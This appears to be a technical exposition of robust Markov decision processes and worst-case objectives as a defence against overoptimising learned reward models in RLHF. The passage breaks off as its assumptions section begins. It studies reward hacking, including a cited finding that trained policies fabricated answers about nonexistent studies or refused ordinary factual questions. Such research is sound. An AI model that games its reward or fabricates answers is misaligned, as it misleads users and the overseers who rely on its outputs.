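# Robust Markov decision processes as a guard against overoptimising a learned reward model

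## Learned rewards, overoptimisation and decisions under an uncertain model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and training adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The score is only an estimate, and where it is too high, training pushes the language model towards a bad response as hard as it would towards a good one. A robust Markov decision process is an older tool from operations research for choosing well when part of a problem's description is uncertain, as the score is in RLHF. It replaces the single estimate of that part with a set of possibilities and looks for the choice whose worst result over the set is best.

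### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a sequence of choices whose consequences may be partly random. Operations researchers developed it in the late 1940s and 1950s, often with inventories in mind, and a shop's inventory still makes a good example. The state is the stock on the shelf, the action is the size of the next order, and the reward is the day's profit. Transition probabilities say how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. A policy is the rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state. The return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $r$ is the expected sum of rewards, with later ones counting for less:

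$$R(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

There is a second way to write this sum. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows, one can count the discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action, and then multiply by the reward there. Scaled so that the shares add up to one, this count is the occupancy measure:

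$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),\qquad (1-\gamma)\,R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Up to a constant factor, the expected return is the average reward under the occupancy measure $d^\pi$. If the reward is off by $e(s,a)$ at each state-action pair, the return is off by the average of $e$ under $d^\pi$, times the same factor. An error at a pair that the policy never visits doesn't affect the return. But training changes the policy, and with it the weights in that average, so an error that was harmless at the start may later dominate the average.

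### From comparisons to a reward model

For a language model, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole response $y$ as the action. Nobody observes the true reward $r(x,y)$. What annotators supply is a verdict on which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and the usual bridge from verdicts to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

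$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is two units higher has an 88% chance. To fit the reward model, which serves as the proxy reward, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to maximise the probability of the verdicts in the data.

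The formula uses only reward differences, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted verdict. Comparisons, however many, can therefore determine only reward differences within a prompt, not the overall level. This does not affect ordinary training, because the shift is the same for every response and cannot change which one is best. But in a worst-case calculation, if the set of possible rewards leaves the levels free, they can fall without limit and every policy looks infinitely bad. Some convention has to fix the level, for example by setting the average reward of the reference policy (the model before preference-based training) to zero.

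The last step optimises the policy against the proxy $\hat r$. Developers rarely maximise the proxy alone. As Liu and colleagues describe, the common objective subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

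Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second measure of departure, the chi-squared divergence, matters for some of the robust methods. Both start from the ratio of new to old probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big],\qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]-1.$$

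The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero when the policies agree. When a policy makes a rare response common, KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the response's new and reference probabilities, while chi-squared grows in proportion to the ratio itself. The KL-penalised objective has the exact solution $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\tau)$. A response's probability relative to the reference policy therefore grows exponentially with its proxy reward, and faster when $\tau$ is smaller.

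A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this goes wrong. A prompt has three possible responses, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 49% each and the third 2%. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% some spurious feature. Suppose that the third response has the feature in full and the others lack it. The proxy rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Across the responses that the reference policy produces, the proxy correlates positively with quality, so a check on ordinary outputs would pass it. The exact solution gives these results as the penalty weakens:

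| Policy | Probability of third response | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| $\tau=0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 | 36 |

At first the policy moves from the second response to the first, and quality rises. Under a weaker penalty it moves to the rare third response, which the proxy overrates. Overoptimisation occurs in this second phase, as quality drops well below its starting point while the proxy reward keeps rising.

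### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the standard measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the gold reward, stood in for the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

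They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward; its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$ by the usual formula. The other method was reinforcement learning proper, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score went on rising. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the measure of distance travelled, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

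$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own pair. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and its predictions then held up to $n=60{,}000$.

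Performance improved smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, which means that a larger reward model mainly delays and softens the decline in gold score. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

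Policies trained with the commonly used KL penalty reached no higher gold score at a given KL divergence than policies trained without it. The penalty acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the proxy tracks the true reward less closely. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the data, so a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then pushes the policy to lengths at which this is no longer true. The problem is one of data coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the responses that the new policy produces. Random noise in the proxy would not be enough to make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent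 noise, and both are normally distributed, then choosing responses with a high proxy reward still raises the true reward, by a fraction $\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$ of the apparent gain, which is never negative.

The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and a gold model, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, and the researchers note that correlation between reward models might prevent the synthetic results from applying to human labels.

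### What later experiments added

The pattern also appears well beyond the original setting. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure, the reinforcement-learning curve above fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The same thing happens when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading responses. In a medical experiment reported in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

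Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no policy within KL budget $K$ that learns from $M$ comparisons can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

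where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first term explains the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The second says that past a certain point a larger budget buys nothing, because the data cannot tell the policy where to go. It follows that the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. To test this they used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy under best-of-$n$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well there, at 0.990, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They tested best-of-$n$ and an idealised version of KL-penalised training, not reinforcement learning itself.

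True quality does not always fall, however. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of one to two billion parameters using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and scored the results with two gold models. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward, yet the gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing. They credit the penalty, and in an exploratory run with a looser one, the gold reward fell further after its peak. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since it keeps the policy too close to its starting point to reach the region where true quality falls steeply.

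A flat average can still hide bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked their trained policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. Policies trained against one proxy reward model, which rewarded confident detail, made up an answer in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against another, which rewarded displays of diligence, made up answers far less often but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither reward model checked facts, and the policies learned whichever behaviour their reward model scored too highly.

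Not every error in a proxy does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a proxy exceeds the true reward by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-$n$ selection against it does no harm, however large $n$ is. An error matters when it favours some responses over others and optimisation can reach the favoured ones. A KL penalty ignores this distinction, because it penalises a given change in probability equally whether or not the proxy is reliable for the responses affected. A more discriminating guard would apply more caution where the evidence leaves the reward more uncertain, which is roughly the aim of a robust formulation.

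### Choosing for the worst case

The underlying principle comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who set it out in the 1940s and in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald proposed judging each decision rule by its largest expected loss across all possible states of the world, and choosing the rule that makes this loss smallest. With rewards instead of losses, this means maximising the minimum expected reward, hence the name maximin.

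A robust MDP applies the rule to policies. The modeller writes down an ambiguity set, which contains every model of the problem that might be true, and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ R(\pi,m).$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case value of the policy. Grand-Clément uses the smallest possible example, with one state, two actions and two candidate rewards. Under the first candidate, only action one earns a reward of 1, and under the second, only action two does. Always taking the same action has a worst-case value of zero. Taking action one with probability $q$ has a worst-case value of $\min\{q,1-q\}$ per step, which is highest at $q=1/2$. The robust policy therefore chooses between the actions with equal probability, although neither reward alone would require randomising. Such hedging is typical of worst-case solutions.

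Early work dealt with uncertain transitions, not uncertain rewards. For example, a shop may know its profit per item but have only a rough estimate of demand. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) traces the model back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern theory began in 2005, when Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave efficient algorithms for sets in which each state-action pair has its own separate range of transition probabilities. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to sets that are separate across states but may link the actions within a state. Both kinds of set are called rectangular, while a coupled set links the errors at different states. The 2013 paper also showed that if the set need not be rectangular, computing the worst-case value of even one fixed policy is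 NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In that case, the best policy may also have to depend on everything that has happened so far.

### Why only the reward is uncertain for a language model

Text generation fits the same framework, with the model choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at each step. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text. This transition is deterministic and known, so unlike demand in the shopkeeper's problem, it doesn't have to be estimated.

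The ambiguity set then needs to contain only rewards. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, study this case, with fixed transitions and a reward known only to lie in a set, and mention rewards learned from human feedback among its uses. Since the reward model scores whole responses, the problem for a language model shortens to

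$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\mathcal{R}$ the ambiguity set. The occupancy measure is now simply the probability of each prompt times the probability that the policy gives each response to it.

The reduction also simplifies the mathematics. Uncertain transitions change which occupancy measures a policy can achieve, and they affect the return non-linearly. With known transitions, the achievable occupancy measures form a fixed convex set, and the return is linear in the reward. Grand-Clément shows that, as a result, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal for any closed and bounded set of rewards, rectangular or not. If the set is also convex, the maximum and minimum can be swapped without changing the value. For a finite list of candidate rewards,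 the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve routinely. A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to write that program out, so practical methods have to approximate it, but they don't face the added hardness of uncertain transitions.

The reduction to a reward-only problem fails when a model sends a query to a search engine, runs a program or waits for a user's reply, because the next piece of text then comes from outside the model. The transition is random, and its probabilities are unknown or known only from samples. If the tools or users in deployment behave differently from those in training, a policy can do badly even when the reward is known perfectly. An ambiguity set made only of rewards offers no protection against this second source of error, which matters for agents that spend much of their time calling tools.

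## How a worst-case objective limits the loss from a wrong reward model

If the true reward lies in the ambiguity set, a few lines of algebra are enough to prove a guarantee for the worst-case policy. The same algebra shows where a policy trained to maximise the proxy reward loses.

### Where an ordinary policy loses

For a language model, let $R(\pi,r)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, averaged over prompts and responses. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the proxy. The ordinary policy $\hat\pi$ maximises $R(\pi,\hat r)$. To judge it, choose any other policy $\pi_c$, called the comparator, and ask how much more $\pi_c$ earns under the true reward. If the comparator is the best possible policy, this loss is the regret. Adding and subtracting two proxy values splits the loss into three parts:

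$$R(\pi_c,r^*)-R(\hat\pi,r^*)=\underbrace{R(\pi_c,r^*)-R(\pi_c,\hat r)}_{\text{underrating of }\pi_c}+\underbrace{R(\pi_c,\hat r)-R(\hat\pi,\hat r)}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{R(\hat\pi,\hat r)-R(\hat\pi,r^*)}_{\text{overrating of }\hat\pi}.$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher proxy value than $\hat\pi$. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the proxy underestimates the comparator's value plus the amount by which it overestimates the optimised policy's value. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise finds that the loss in training with a KL penalty depends on the quality of the learned reward under both policies.

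The proxy's error on the comparator is an ordinary estimation error that may go either way, because the comparator doesn't depend on the data. Its error on the optimised policy tends to be an overestimate, because that policy is chosen for scoring well on the proxy, and overrated responses are the most likely to score well. Suppose that 100 responses are equally good and the proxy's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The proxy will overrate the top-scoring response by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, although its expected error on any response chosen in advance is zero. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this kind of error decision-dependent, because optimisation changes which responses the reward model scores.

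### What the worst case removes

Now replace the proxy value by the worst-case value over an ambiguity set $\mathcal R$, and let $\pi_w$ be the policy that maximises it:

$$\underline R(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}R(\pi,r),\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_\pi \underline R(\pi).$$

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, give a particularly clean version of the argument. They split the loss as before, with $\underline R$ in the place of the proxy value:

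$$R(\pi_c,r^*)-R(\pi_w,r^*)=\big[R(\pi_c,r^*)-\underline R(\pi_c)\big]+\big[\underline R(\pi_c)-\underline R(\pi_w)\big]+\big[\underline R(\pi_w)-R(\pi_w,r^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket is again at most zero, this time because $\pi_w$ has the highest worst-case value. The last bracket is where containment comes in. If $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal R$, then the minimum over $\mathcal R$ cannot exceed the value under $r^*$, so the last bracket is at most zero too. What remains is

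$$R(\pi_c,r^*)-R(\pi_w,r^*)\;\le\;R(\pi_c,r^*)-\underline R(\pi_c)\;\le\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}R(\pi_c,r)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}R(\pi_c,r).$$

The right-hand side is the width of the range of values that the comparator could have under the rewards in the set. It does not depend on the policy that training chose. That policy may still produce responses on which the proxy is badly wrong, but only if its value stays high under every reward in the set.

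Suppose the evidence puts the reward of response A between 0.65 and 0.75 and that of response B between 0.40 and 1.20, with the proxy at the midpoints. The ordinary policy picks B because its proxy reward is 0.80, compared with 0.70 for A, and it may lose as much as 0.35 against A. The worst-case policy picks A because its lowest possible reward is 0.65, compared with 0.40 for B. It may lose up to 0.55 against B, if B's reward is 1.20 and A's is 0.65. This is within the guarantee, which allows a loss against B of up to 0.80, the width of B's range. A worst-case policy can do worse than an ordinary one, and will tend to when the proxy happens to be right about the uncertain response.

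Containment also guarantees that the true value of $\pi_w$ is at least $\underline R(\pi_w)$, which a developer can in principle compute without knowing $r^*$. An ordinary policy's true value is not guaranteed to reach its proxy value.

Li and colleagues observe that a set containing only the true reward would reduce the loss to zero, but noisy data cannot identify that reward exactly, so the set has to be large enough to contain it with reasonable probability. Making the set larger than that increases its width, and therefore the bound on the loss.

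### Subtracting a baseline

Because comparisons leave the reward level for each prompt undetermined, as noted earlier, the worst-case value as just defined can fall without limit, or only as far as some arbitrary cap allows. The remedy is to evaluate each candidate reward only by how much better the policy does than a fixed baseline under that same reward:

$$\underline R_{\text{rel}}(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[R(\pi,r)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},r)\big].$$

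A constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt now cancels. The guarantee is unchanged, because subtracting $R(\pi_{\text{ref}},r^*)$ from the true values of both $\pi_c$ and $\pi_w$ doesn't alter the difference between them. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) centres its analysis on the reference policy in this way. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) likewise defines data coverage using reward differences from a baseline policy.

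The baseline also changes how an ordinary policy's loss divides between the two errors. In the earlier example, three responses have true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and proxy rewards 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. An ordinary policy without a penalty always gives the third response, and loses 0.50 against a comparator that always gives the first. On the raw rewards, the proxy underrates the comparator by 0.36 and overrates the optimised policy by 0.24, so the comparator's error is larger. When rewards are measured from the reference policy's reward, the errors become 0.07 and 0.53, so nearly all of the error falls on the response that training selected. The total is 0.50 either way, because the middle part of the loss, the comparator's proxy reward minus the optimised policy's, is −0.10 in both cases.

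When the reference policy is the baseline, $\underline R_{\text{rel}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is zero. The worst-case policy scores at least as high as the reference policy, so its worst-case improvement cannot be negative. Under containment, its true reward therefore cannot be lower than that of the model before preference-based training. This guarantee is weak in that keeping the old model would also satisfy it, but it rules out overoptimisation that pushes the true reward below its starting point.

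### From training error to error on a new policy

The guarantee concerns the width of a set, while developers usually measure a reward model's error on data like its training data. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses in those data and let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the proxy's error, after choosing levels that make the two rewards comparable. Suppose that the mean squared error under $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The error on a new policy $\pi$ is an average of the same function $e$ with different weights, so

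$$\big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[e]\big|=\Big|\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e\Big]\Big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[e^2]}\le\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)}.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second uses the identity $\mathbb E_\mu[(\pi/\mu)^2] = \mathbb E_\pi[\pi/\mu]$, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence. An error proportional to $\pi/\mu$ reaches the bound, so the bound cannot be tightened without knowing more about the error. So if the ambiguity set contains every reward within mean squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the proxy, the worst-case value of a policy is its proxy value minus $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)}$. When $\mu$ is the baseline, the 1 under the square root disappears. Huang and colleagues prove a version for reward differences, which are all that can be learned from comparisons.

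Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a policy puts half its probability on a response to which the training data gave probability 0.0001. That response contributes $0.5^2/0.0001=2{,}500$ to $1+\chi^2$, and the rest of the policy contributes at least 0.25. The square root of the total is about 50, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives a bound of about 5. An error of 10 on that one response is enough to produce a loss of this size. It adds only $0.0001\times 10^2=0.01$ to the mean squared error, which is the most that $\varepsilon^2$ allows, but the new policy gives the response half the time, so its expected reward is off by 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward advantage of 5 raises a response's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 99.3%.

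The KL divergence barely reflects the danger. If the policy leaves the other responses in their original proportions, its KL divergence from the training distribution is about 3.9. Best-of-135 sampling has the same KL divergence (assuming that no two responses tie), but raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 135. Its $1+\chi^2$ is about 68, so the bound is 0.82. Two policies with the same KL divergence can thus differ sixfold in the damage that a reward model of a given accuracy could do.

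One can therefore infer little about regret from low training error without also knowing how far the policy will move. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that, for a given data distribution, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions permit high regret. The formula above explains both results. A response with data probability $p$ can have a reward error of up to $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. If $p$ has a known minimum, a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps the error small for every response. But a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and no reward model will ever reach the accuracy of $10^{-15}$ that this would require.

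An example from Huang and colleagues shows that a learned reward model can have low training error and still lead to high regret. A single prompt has four responses. The reference policy gives the safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and a filler response otherwise, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data. Two reward functions are possible. Both assign 0.5 to the safe response and 0 to the filler. One assigns 1 to the first rare response and 0 to the second, and the other reverses these values. With $n=100$, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit equally well, so the fitting procedure may return the wrong one. The wrong function's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.1, and it would be smaller for larger $n$.

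Optimising this wrong reward without a penalty produces a policy that always gives the worthless rare response and loses 0.5 against the safe one. With a KL penalty of $\tau=0.1$, the policy still gives the worthless response 60% of the time and loses 0.30. A stronger penalty would help here, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which no penalty strength works well. The worst-case objective uses an ambiguity set that contains both rewards. Always giving the safe response has a worst-case value of 0.5, the highest any policy can achieve, so the worst-case policy loses nothing against the safe response whichever reward is true.

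### Why the data need cover only one good policy

Write $C(\pi)=1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)$ for the coverage coefficient of a policy. It equals 1 when the policy matches the data and grows as the policy puts more weight on responses that are rare there. Suppose again that the proxy's root-mean-square error is at most $\varepsilon$, and that the ambiguity set contains every reward within that distance. Putting the results together gives

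$$\text{ordinary policy: loss}\le\varepsilon\Big(\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\Big),\qquad \text{worst-case policy: loss}\le 2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}.$$

The factor of two arises because the true reward and the worst candidate may each be a distance $\varepsilon$ from the proxy, on opposite sides. Nobody knows in advance which ordinary policy $\hat\pi$ training will produce, so a guarantee made before training must assume that the data cover every policy that training might produce, a condition known as all-policy coverage. For the worst-case policy, the data need to cover only the comparator. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods without this caution may produce a policy far worse than a well-covered one unless the data cover the whole policy class.

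All-policy coverage can be impossible to arrange. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, consider a tree of choices in which each path from root to leaf is a policy. With two options at each of 40 steps there are about a trillion paths, and whatever the data distribution, some path has a coverage coefficient of at least a trillion. Text has this tree structure because a language model's state includes every token written so far. In many other Markov decision processes, different histories lead to the same state, so data about one history also apply to the others. In text, small changes in each token's probability multiply over the response. If a policy makes each token of a 200-token response 13% more likely, the whole response becomes about $e^{25}$, or 70 billion, times more likely. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with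 General Preference Model* (2024) cites a measurement by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between the trained and initial policies exceeded $e^{25}$ during RLHF. The square root of $e^{25}$ is about 270,000, so for such a policy the bound on the ordinary policy's loss is useless at any realistic $\varepsilon$.

The bound for a worst-case policy holds for all comparators at once, so we can choose the comparator that makes it most informative. If the data come from the reference policy and the comparator gives only the better half of that policy's responses, in their original proportions, then $C(\pi_c)=2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case policy then loses at most 0.28 against the comparator. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the bound against it will be loose, but, as Jiang and Xie point out, we can still compare with a good policy that the data cover well. If every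 well-covered policy is mediocre, the worst-case policy may be mediocre too, and the remedy is to collect different data.

A large coefficient doesn't prove that a policy will do badly, because it describes the most harmful reward error that the training error permits. Knowing the form of the reward can make the coefficient much smaller. The definition in *Sail into the Headwind* considers only the errors possible within a given class of reward models, and measures how large such an error can be on the policy relative to its size on the data. If the reward is linear in a few features, a response that never appeared in the data may still have good coverage, because the weights on its features can be estimated from other responses.

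### A worked case with linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, carry out the whole programme for linear rewards, from comparisons to an ambiguity set and from the set to a guarantee. They assume that

$$r^*(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and $\theta^*$ holds their unknown weights. For a language model, the features would come from the last layer before the output. The data consist of $n$ comparisons, and comparison $i$ contributes the difference $z_i$ between the features of its two responses. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood gives an estimate $\hat\theta$.

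The matrix $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ records which feature differences the data have tested and how often. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in the set

$$\Theta=\Big\{\theta:\ \sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta)}\le f\Big\},\qquad f=C_0\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $C_0$ is a numerical constant, $B$ is an upper bound on the length of $\theta$, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the set bounded in directions missing from the data. The set is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate, and it is wider along feature differences that appear less often in the comparisons. Its radius $f$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

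The minimum of a linear function over an ellipsoid has an exact formula, so the worst-case value needs no search. Let $m_\pi$ be the policy's average features minus a fixed vector $v$. Leaving aside the limit on the length of $\theta$, Zhu and colleagues obtain

$$\underline R(\pi)=m_\pi^\top\hat\theta-f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}m_\pi\big\|.$$

The first part is the ordinary estimate. The second is a penalty that grows with the policy's reliance on poorly tested features. Maximising the difference gives what they call the pessimistic estimator. The general argument then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss against a comparator is at most

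$$2f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}m_{\pi_c}\big\|.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound if their mix stays the same and $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/n$. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given level of coverage.

The vector $v$ serves as the baseline. In their example, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so comparing them tests only the second feature. With $v=0$, the penalty on the response $(1,1)$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks because of the first feature, which doesn't affect the choice between the two. With $v=(1,0)$, the first feature cancels and the penalty stays bounded. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

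Zhu and colleagues also construct a case in which the ordinary estimator fails however many comparisons it has:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the last is between responses 2 and 3. The first feature is harmful, with a true weight of −1, but only the last comparison tests it. Response 2 is worse than response 3 but wins that comparison with a probability of about 27%. When it does, the maximum likelihood estimate gives the first feature a positive weight, and the ordinary policy chooses response 1 or 2 over response 4, for a loss of at least 1. The average loss stays above 0.1 for every $n$, because the extra comparisons are all between responses 1 and 2 and so don't test the first feature.

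With response 3 as the worst-case policy's baseline, $v=0$ and response 3 has a worst-case value of exactly zero. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, response 1 has a worst-case value of at most −0.9 and response 2 of at most −1, whatever the result of the single comparison. The worst-case policy can always choose response 3, so it never loses more than 0.1. The comparisons never included response 4, but they still cover it well because it differs from response 3 only in the second feature, which the other $n-1$ comparisons test thoroughly. With enough data, the policy moves to response 4 and the loss vanishes.

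The radius in these results grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB})$ and $L$ limits the length of the feature vectors, so that no reward exceeds $LB$ in size. If $LB=1$, then $1/\gamma$ is about 10. If $LB=5$, it is about 22,000. When two responses differ greatly in reward, the better one nearly always wins, so the comparisons give little information about how large the difference is. Huang and colleagues find a similar exponential factor in their guarantee and regard it as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The bounds are therefore more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for predicting its size.

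Zhu and colleagues saw their analysis as a rationale for the penalties that developers already used to keep a policy near its starting point. Staying close to the data is sound advice, but the later example with the two rare responses shows that closeness in KL divergence doesn't bound the error as the analysis requires.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The three-part argument is short because its assumptions do most of the work. The general guarantee needs the following:

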